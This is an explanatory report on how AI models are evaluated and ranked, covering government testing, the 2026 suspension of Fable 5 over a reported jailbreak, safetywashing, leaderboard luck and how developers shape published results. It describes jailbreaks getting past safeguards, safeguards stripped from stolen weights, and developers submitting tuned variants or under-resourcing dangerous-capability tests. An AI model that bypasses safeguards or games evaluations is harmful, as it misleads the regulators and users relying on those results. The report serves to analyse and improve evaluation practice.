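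A better objection is that CAISI did not test all the models under the same conditions. It ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, without the protections a commercial host might add, while three of the four American models were closed and available only through their developers' services. The figures, like Artificial Analysis's scores, are therefore more useful to an official worried about misuse than to one choosing a hosted service for a tax office.

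CAISI also had an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI policy called for evaluating Chinese models and increasing exports of American ones, and CAISI belongs to the department that promotes those exports. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and outsiders have an unusually good chance of checking them. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat that half of the comparison. They can't repeat the other half because the American models are closed, and the developers may since have changed or withdrawn them.

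Accurate results can still mislead officials if they are published selectively. If a government publishes its tests of foreign models but not of domestic ones, officials elsewhere will know far more about the foreign models' faults than about the domestic models'. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing safety reports altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, and Congress had been asking why since August.

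### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable has strong safeguards against such use. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* reported the company's claim that none of the hackers who tested those safeguards had got past them. Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

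Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None of them had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials who had helped to produce this reassuring result took action against the same model within days.

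Evidence from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, changed officials' minds. The researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A White House official called the export controls "a last resort".

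Anthropic also identifies the Amazon report as the trigger, so that much is well established, but it is less clear why officials found the report so alarming. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government had not published its letter and that most public accounts were second-hand, often from people with a stake in the matter. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials described their evidence only verbally.

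One report alleged that officials also suspected a group linked to China of gaining access. Hoefer traces this claim to a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, or whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. The government's legal argument doesn't settle whether the group gained access. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter cited a power to prevent diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China. Officials can use that power when they see an unacceptable risk, without showing that anybody has already gained access.

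If Anthropic's account is right, the finding was weaker evidence than the response to it suggests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same problems to its own older models and to competitors' models, and that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too.

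Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find some narrow jailbreaks, because no developer can prevent them all. If testers can find one in both well-protected and poorly protected models, finding one hardly helps an official tell which kind Fable is. A jailbreak matters if it lets an attacker do something that other models don't. But outsiders cannot check whether this one does, because Anthropic's own staff ran the comparison and Amazon's report is not public.

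Officials who could not judge the finding still had a reason to act quickly, because they could lift a suspension within days but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Both arguments depend on how likely serious harm was, and the government has not published an estimate.

There is just as little public information about why the government relented. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos again, writing that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls four days later. The letter lifting them listed promises from Anthropic, such as telling the government about malicious activity, according to The Indian Express'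 *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The published extract of the letter does not mention a test score.

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's assessment would be valuable evidence, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The 99% figure is also for a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

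Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. With an agreed scale, officials and Anthropic would have had something specific to argue about in June. Regulators would need their own experts to use it well, because the companies drafting it also sell the models it will be used to judge.

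### Testing in secret

Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

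The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said the framework left out open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce the main ones.

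The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. It sees an evaluation as a second opinion that should tell the public whether a company's claims are sound. If nobody outside knows who the evaluators are, what they test or what they find, the public has to take the government's word as well as the company's. Cato adds that people may suspect a model was approved out of favouritism or denied approval because of a political grudge.

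There are strong reasons for some secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Test questions would also lose their value if they leaked. Cato accepts that some details should stay classified but sees no reason to hide definitions or criteria. The government could also publish the names of the models it has reviewed and a short verdict on each without revealing any test questions.

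Cato assumes that the framework exists to build public trust. The executive order's stated aims are innovation, cyber defence and American leadership, and it never mentions reassuring the public. A secret test could serve those aims well if it led a developer to fix a flaw before release. But the public would learn very little from the model's release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer could in principle release a model after a poor result, and outsiders would not know whether the model had passed, failed or skipped the review.

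The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres don't take money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in whether a model counts as "covered". But government agencies fund them, so they would do less to remove the suspicion of political favouritism.

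The administration has reassured the public more directly through a voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). The auditors' reports go to company boards, so officials may again have to rely on a company's description of what its auditor found.

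### How much can officials check themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest public record of testing. It reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and developers often give it access before a release, as Anthropic did with Fable. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so if a developer refuses, the institute can test only what any customer can use.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It does have access to many important models through testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and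 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The NSA presumably has much more expertise in hacking, but its benchmarks are classified.

Unlike the British and American testers, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that obstructs it. The European Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research, robotics and industrial policy. The office will therefore need outside contractors for much of its testing, and enough expertise to judge their work.

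Staff and access help only if testers look at the right material. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test might check only whether an agent had booked the correct flight. The agent could have made a serious mistake along the way, and testers would find it only by reading every step. A regulator who sees only the score would also miss the mistake, so the EU's right to ask for transcripts may be more useful than its right to a report.

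The American states have the widest gap between power and expertise. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and its attorney general brings the cases. Neither office runs a laboratory that tests AI models. The federal order provides for sharing classified assessments with developers and researchers, but not with state officials. The NSA could therefore know that Halden's model had done well on a much harder hacking test, while the California official reading Halden's filing knew only the 12% figure.

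## Do published rankings help the developers already ahead?

An official who cannot judge Halden's 12% may find a ranking easier to use, because it at least puts the companies in order. Customers, investors and reporters may rely on it for the same reason. A ranking amplifies the leaders' advantage if it brings them more trust, customers, capital or influence than their lead in quality warrants.

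A large market share does not by itself show amplification. If two models cost the same but one gets 82% of tasks right and the other 80%, every buyer has a good reason to choose the better one. A tiny lead can therefore justify a huge share, though it would not justify much more trust in the developer. Lambert and Brand (2026) similarly argue in *The ATOM Report* that a small performance lead among open-weight models can create a large lead in use because people pick the best model by default. To demonstrate amplification, researchers would need to find out what the same buyers would have chosen without the ranking. None of the AI studies below does that, so their evidence concerns whether each proposed mechanism works and how leaders have fared.

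### Which companies get a grade

The Future of Life Institute mainly grades companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. It chooses them partly by their rank on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The institute is therefore unlikely to grade a small developer with a modest model, even one with excellent safety practices, unless it needs a company from that developer's continent.

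This is a sensible way to choose companies if the most capable models pose the greatest risks. It gives capable developers more attention, which they may not want. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute made its selection. The institute kept the company for one more edition because of its sustained investment, and gave it an F.

Companies without a grade might still lose a little trust. In the labelling experiments, people trusted an unlabelled system a little less if they had also seen a labelled one. But for the index to have this effect, readers would have to notice that a company was missing.

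### What a good grade costs

Several of the institute's indicators reward work that needs money and specialists. A company gets credit for running human uplift trials, paying people who find flaws, publishing technical safety research and supporting outside researchers. The last two are among the four indicators in the Existential Safety domain. If reviewers weighted the four equally, those two would account for a twelfth of the overall grade.

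Some of this advantage is deserved, because an uplift trial produces real evidence about a model's dangers. The advantage becomes unfair when spending improves the paperwork more than the safety. A company with 30 employees might explain its safeguards adequately in two pages, yet look less thorough than one with a department to write its framework.

Money probably makes a high grade easier to reach, but it does not guarantee one. Google DeepMind and Meta have two of the richest companies in the world behind them, yet Anthropic beat both, and Meta scored only half as much as Anthropic. xAI has raised billions of dollars and still finished below Z.ai, a much smaller company. A developer can also earn some credit at little expense, for example by publishing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.

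### When a safety test measures ability

Leading developers could also gain if safety tests partly measured how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They first used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score. This method finds the weighted combination of results that best separates the models. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

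They then calculated how closely the order of the models on each safety benchmark matched their order on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Every safety benchmark is scored so that higher means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
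| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
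| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. With only 26 models, a correlation between about -0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and human-written jailbreaks are best read as showing no clear relationship.

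The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

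Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. One of their examples is Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. The questions in that part come with a text that contains the answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes them only for comparison with questions where the text leaves the answer unclear.

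A more capable model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, and its users benefit. But a high TruthfulQA score is little reason to think that its developer has taken more care over safety than rivals have. The most capable models in the study were also the most sycophantic and showed the most knowledge of biological weapons, so a ranking based on tests of those two traits would have favoured weaker models.

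This mechanism can't explain much of how the Future of Life Institute's index ranks developers. Benchmark results make up four of the nine indicators in one of the six domains, or about 7% of the overall grade if reviewers weight the nine equally. The mechanism matters more for leaderboards and for launch announcements that present a few favourable scores.

The correlations also come from models that are more than two years old. Saturated tests, such as the two in HELM Safety, no longer give the most capable models much advantage. Leading developers' models differed widely in Gray Swan's reward hacking results, so a ranking on that test would not simply match a ranking by capability.

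### How luck picks a winner

Even a test that measures the right thing can exaggerate the leader's quality. Suppose ten developers each enter a model that would solve 70% of all possible tasks of some kind, but the benchmark contains only 100 of those tasks. If luck affects each model independently, the highest of the ten scores will average about 77 and the lowest about 63. Readers would see, on average, a gap of about 14 points between two equally good models. On a fresh set of tasks, the winner would average 70.

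This is the winner's curse, in which the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true quality. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the average winning score would fall to about 73.5, so halving the exaggeration takes four times as many tasks. The effect is smaller for real models because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together.

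The winner's curse favours developers with many entries, whether or not they are established companies. In the example, each developer has a one in ten chance of coming first, but a company that had entered five of the ten models would have a one in two chance. Developers that test many variants privately and publish only the best gain the same advantage.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that needs only each model's result on each task. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the models on that sample, and calculated how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark.

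The average excess across 5,000 such draws shows how much luck adds to a winner's score on 268 tasks. Luck adds less when there are more tasks, so Xu and colleagues adjust the average to 500 tasks by multiplying it by the square root of 268/500, about 0.73, and subtract the result from the published top score. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because using full-sized draws would mean assuming that the small gaps on the published leaderboard are real, when luck may have caused them.

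In February 2026, two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified shared first place with 79.2%. Luck probably added 0.9 points to their scores, and correcting for it lowers both to 78.3%. The same correction lowers the third entry from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The order is uncertain. In the same draws, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top tier because those entries' likely ranks overlap, using ranges that cover 80% of the draws. A more cautious reader could use ranges that cover 99%, which would put 29 entries in the top tier.

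Both leading entries ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it, and at least four of the top seven used an Anthropic model. Anthropic therefore had several chances to supply the winning model. It at least partly earned that advantage, since the teams that built those entries presumably chose its models because they were good.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

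Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half at random 200 times, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73. They also simulated benchmarks on which they knew each model's true ability. In these simulations, the correction cut the average exaggeration from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical size of the error in a single result only from 1.97 to 1.55. It is therefore much better at removing the overall bias than at estimating one winner's true score.

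The correction adjusts only for luck in the choice of tasks. It can't detect whether a model was trained on the questions or whether its developer withheld worse results. It can also overcorrect when real differences between models are about as large as the noise. Publishing the tiers would probably do more to prevent undeserved gains than publishing the corrected scores, because a 13-way tie for first place gives developers little to advertise.

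Anthropic came first in two consecutive editions of the safety index, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its rank. However, a bias shared by the reviewers could have produced both results.

### Could an early lead feed on itself?

A high score might bring in customers and investors, whose money would pay for the research behind the next high score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation that includes this loop. It has six imaginary developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

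In each round, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. The evaluator then publishes scores, accidents happen, and the news outlet reports on both. Customers decide whether to switch based partly on the leaderboard and partly on experience, and then the regulator and the funders act. A developer with more customers has more revenue for research, which raises its later scores.

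The simulation also includes effects that hold leaders back. Progress grows with the square root of a developer's budget, so quadrupling the budget only doubles progress. An accident lowers customer satisfaction more for a dominant developer than for a small one. In one run, the leader gained customers until round 25, when a critical accident reduced its market share by 36 percentage points. By the end of the run, it had recovered to about 68% of the market.

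Dave and colleagues mainly studied the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match what the benchmark measures. A score higher than satisfaction overstates what these customers get. The researchers compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and exact scoring weights the evaluator keeps secret, often to stop developers from training for the questions.

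When language models made the strategic decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning, which depended mostly on medical knowledge. The private version happened to give reasoning more weight, and developers in the simulation had invested more in general reasoning, so scores rose even though the models had become no more useful to medical customers. Keeping a benchmark private can therefore raise a developer's score for a strength that the benchmark's users did not ask for.

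This is a useful hypothesis, but the simulation can't show that it happens in real markets. The researchers set the scoring weights and customers' needs themselves, and they warn that their results depend on these choices. If only the most safety-conscious customers count, the result reverses on four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation can't be checked against the real market because nobody can directly observe a model's true ability or customer satisfaction.

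The simulation is even weaker evidence about investors. In some runs, the funders followed fixed rules. Corporate funders gave more to developers with a larger market share because the researchers had programmed them to. Venture capital funders were programmed to favour growth but give less to developers that already had a large share. Neither rule included benchmark scores, so in those runs scores affected funding only indirectly, through customers and news coverage. In other runs, language models played the funders and could respond to the leaderboard directly, but their choices can't show how real investors behave.

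In their simulation, Dave and colleagues also let the evaluator sell extra attempts and early access to new tests. They measured market concentration on a scale that reaches 1 when one company has every customer. When fixed rules made the decisions, concentration rose by 0.041, which could easily be chance. When language models made them, it fell by 0.029, but that result comes from only two pairs of runs. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether these sales raise or lower concentration.

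### What happened when people could see what was popular

The best causal evidence that a visible ranking can create success comes from a music experiment. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, describes Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands.

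The researchers assigned visitors at random. Some saw no information about other people's choices, so the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the researchers could compare how the same songs did across all eight.

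Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when visitors could see the download counts. Different songs also won in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

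In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed some visitors a false chart with the order of popularity reversed. Many previously unpopular songs then gained real downloads because they appeared popular. The best songs still tended to recover over time, and visitors who saw a false chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

Music Lab shows that a ranking can bring its leaders more success than their quality warrants. But a visible ranking also made success less predictable, because it amplified whichever song got ahead early, even if it wasn't the best. In AI, the same process could help a lucky newcomer as much as an established company.

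The comparison with songs has limits. A song is easy to try, and people can reasonably disagree about which is best. A bank choosing an AI model can test it on its own documents and has much more to lose from a poor choice. A safety index reports experts' opinions rather than other customers' choices. On Arena, voters compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, so they can't simply vote for the current leader.

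The closest equivalent to Music Lab's download counts is probably the public usage chart on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter could run a similar experiment by hiding the chart from a random half of new customers. If those customers used the top-ranked models less than the other new customers did, the chart itself would be bringing business to the developers of those models.

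### Leaders that fell and rivals that caught up

Meta lost its lead among open-weight models within months, which suggests that rankings don't strongly protect leaders. In January 2025, Meta's models processed 37.4% of the tokens (pieces of text) handled by the leading open models on OpenRouter. Meta released Llama 4 in April, after testing 27 variants privately on Arena. By August, its share had fallen to zero, according to Lambert and Brand.

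The fall was probably less complete than it sounds. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so the zero means no Meta model was among them. People also kept downloading Meta's older models to run themselves, and in March 2026 Meta was still second in total downloads, with 476 million. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models much more easily than a hospital that has built software around one.

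The companies that replaced Meta won large shares. DeepSeek's models handled as much as 75.6% of these tokens in June 2025, but only 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January. Meta's decline is good evidence against lasting dominance, but it doesn't rule out a temporary boost for whichever company is leading at the time.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined a wider range of developers, using Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations and OpenRouter data that included closed models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew to 2.4 times what it had been. On Arena's scale, voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about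 64% of the time.

Developers also caught up fastest where they were furthest behind. In categories such as coding and creative writing, a developer that trailed its best rival by an extra 10 points gained an extra 4.8 points with its later models. Raman and colleagues explain this with a model in which each further improvement is harder to achieve, so a leader that has already made the easy improvements advances slowly and its rivals can catch up.

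Usage became less concentrated over the same period. Raman and colleagues measured this by the effective number of developers, which counts a developer with little business as a fraction of one. Four developers with equal shares give an effective number of four, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number on OpenRouter rose to 2.7 times its starting level.

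Models within 150 points of Arena's leader still handled 70% of the tokens in the data. Customers may follow the leaderboard, or they may like the same models as Arena's voters. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether public evaluation caused any of these changes. OpenRouter also handles only part of the world's AI use, and software automatically chooses the model for some of its traffic.

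When competing models are close in quality, the winner's extra gains are harder to justify. As the true differences between models shrink, their order depends more on chance, but a leaderboard still puts one first. First place can therefore become more misleading as rivals catch up.

Rank changes in the safety index are weaker evidence against amplification, because Meta and xAI had almost equal scores before Meta moved ahead. The top three stayed in the same order, which could mean that leaders keep an unearned advantage or that they continue to do better on the institute's measures.

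### Does a C+ help the company that gets it?

A company can gain trust from a ranking only if people have some view of the company. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys in which the polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who don't. The table compares these figures with the grades in the institute's previous index, published in December 2025.

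| Brand | Index grade, December 2025 | Net trust, March and April 2026 | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 8 | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 9 | 44% | −2.2 |
| Google's Gemini | C | 23 | 47% | +6.0 |
| Meta AI | D | 8 | 32% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek | D | 0 | 68% | −1.5 |
| xAI | D | about −2 | 80% | −5.5 |

The three brands with the better grades gained an average of 1.7 points over the year, and the three with Ds lost an average of 4. This is consistent with published rankings helping the developers already ahead, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only six brands, and more than half of the year had passed before the December grades came out. The same events could have lowered both a company's grade and the public's trust in it.

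The results for individual developers match the grades less closely. Anthropic had the top grade but no more net trust than Meta AI. Gemini gained the most net trust despite a lower grade than OpenAI, whose net trust fell. Gemini reaches people through products they already use, which may matter far more than an index few of them have read.

Trust in a product can also differ from trust in its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust of 18, twice OpenAI's 9, and its figure had fallen by 1.4 points in a year. In India, ChatGPT's net trust was 72.5 and had risen by almost 10 points. People in both countries could read the same safety grades, so local experience and news coverage probably explain most of the difference between the countries.

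Trust in the industry as a whole fell during the winter. Average net trust in ten AI brands fell from a peak of 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026. In a separate survey in May, 36% of Americans said they did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August. The decline in brand trust began before the December index came out, so the index can't have started it. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with news of layoffs, mental health incidents and faked images. The surveys ended before the July 2026 index came out, so they can't show how people reacted to its grades.

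A C+ for the leader could lower trust in the whole industry and still help the leader against its rivals. Suppose a reader trusts Anthropic at 60 out of 100 and its competitors at 55. After learning the grades, the reader lowers Anthropic to 55 and the others to 40, so Anthropic's lead grows from 5 points to 15. This would be amplification only if the wider lead exceeded the real difference in how carefully the companies behave.

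The effect depends on what the reader expected. Someone who thought the leading company deserved an A will probably trust it less after seeing a C+, while someone who thought all AI companies were reckless may trust it more. For the 73% of Americans who had no opinion of Anthropic, a news story about its C+ might be one of the first things they learn about it, so the grade could influence them more than it influences people who know the company well.

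## How can a developer shape the results published about it?

Morning Consult could survey Americans about Anthropic without the company's help, but people who test or grade AI models usually need the developer's cooperation, or at least its documents. The developer decides which model they see and for how long, and often what readers learn afterwards. Some of these decisions are meant to make the developer look good. Many are ordinary parts of building and selling a model, but they can change a published result just as much.

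### Which test, which model and how much effort

A developer chooses which tests to include in its system card. A patient reader with no technical skill can spot a missing test by comparing the card with a rival's, or with the card for the developer's previous model. But the reader can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and left out a result it disliked.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to enter. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the Llama 4 entry that ranked high on Chatbot Arena was not the released model. It was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customised to please human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the public version to the leaderboard.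 A careful reader might have wondered about the word "Experimental", but could not have worked out how the public model would rank.

The effort behind a score is harder to see, and a developer's incentives differ from test to test. On a mathematics benchmark the developer wants a high score, so its staff will use good tools and plenty of computing power. On a test for dangerous hacking abilities, a low score makes it easier to release the model. If the card gives the number of attempts and the computing budget for the mathematics test but not for the hacking test, outsiders have reason to give the low hacking score less weight.

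### Before or after the safeguards

A model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may have refused. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse and filters that screen requests and answers. Some developers train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they have to build an unrestricted version for the test.

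Suppose two models each complete 2 of 100 hacking tasks with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first still completes 2 and the second completes 60. A published score of 2% is accurate for both, and it indicates how much help an ordinary user with bad intentions would get. But the second model would be far more useful to anyone who got past the safeguards, either by finding a reliable jailbreak or by removing them from a stolen copy or from weights the developer released.

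The result without safeguards is also incomplete, because a reader who saw only the 60% could not tell whether the safeguards stop nearly all of those attacks or none. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a dangerous model with reliable refusals may be suitable for a controlled online service but not for release as open weights. A developer may be able to release a model that complies with every request if the model has no dangerous abilities, but needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable one.

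Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published about dangerous abilities in models from 2024:

| Developer | Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Detailed | Detailed |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | None | Some, but no refusal rates |
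| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 | None | A brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek | V3 | None | None |

Meta's entry is unclear because the one sentence it published on chemical, biological and nuclear risks did not identify the version it had tested. In a separate hacking study, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", yet they still refused some requests. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal" precisely either. Readers can check whether a card names the version tested, but they cannot check whether a version described as unrestricted had any restrictions left.

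Developers have since replaced all these models, so the review shows readers what to look for in a 2026 system card, not what the cards contain. The distinction still matters for models such as Claude Fable 5, which has the same hacking ability as Mythos and only its safeguards to keep users from accessing it.

### Who evaluates, and what they get to see

Inviting an outside evaluator is useful evidence that a developer is careful, but the developer usually chooses the evaluator and sets the terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides those terms into access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

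With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the replies. With "grey-box" access, it also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The evaluator can then notice when the model nearly gave the right answer. "White-box" access covers the whole model and includes permission to train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't.

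Evaluators often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a month could find out why a task failed, repair the tools and try again, but one with a few days may only be able to record the failure.

The same testers could search thoroughly or superficially for a dangerous ability, depending on what the developer lets them do. Failing to find the ability is less reassuring when they were less likely to find it.

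Charnock and colleagues report that by January 2026 some evaluators were getting more time and could read models' written reasoning, though most still had days rather than weeks. The EU's Code of Practice now calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large improvement, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result.

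Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and a leaked version without safeguards could help criminals. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Short or shallow access is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide, though it still makes the result less informative.

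If a card names the evaluator and gives the dates of the evaluation, an outsider can judge whether the evaluator had enough time to support the claim. The outsider won't learn what the evaluator asked for and didn't get unless the evaluator publishes its own account, which a confidentiality agreement may limit. The outsider also won't know whether the company passed over a tougher evaluator, or whether the one it chose hoped to be invited back.

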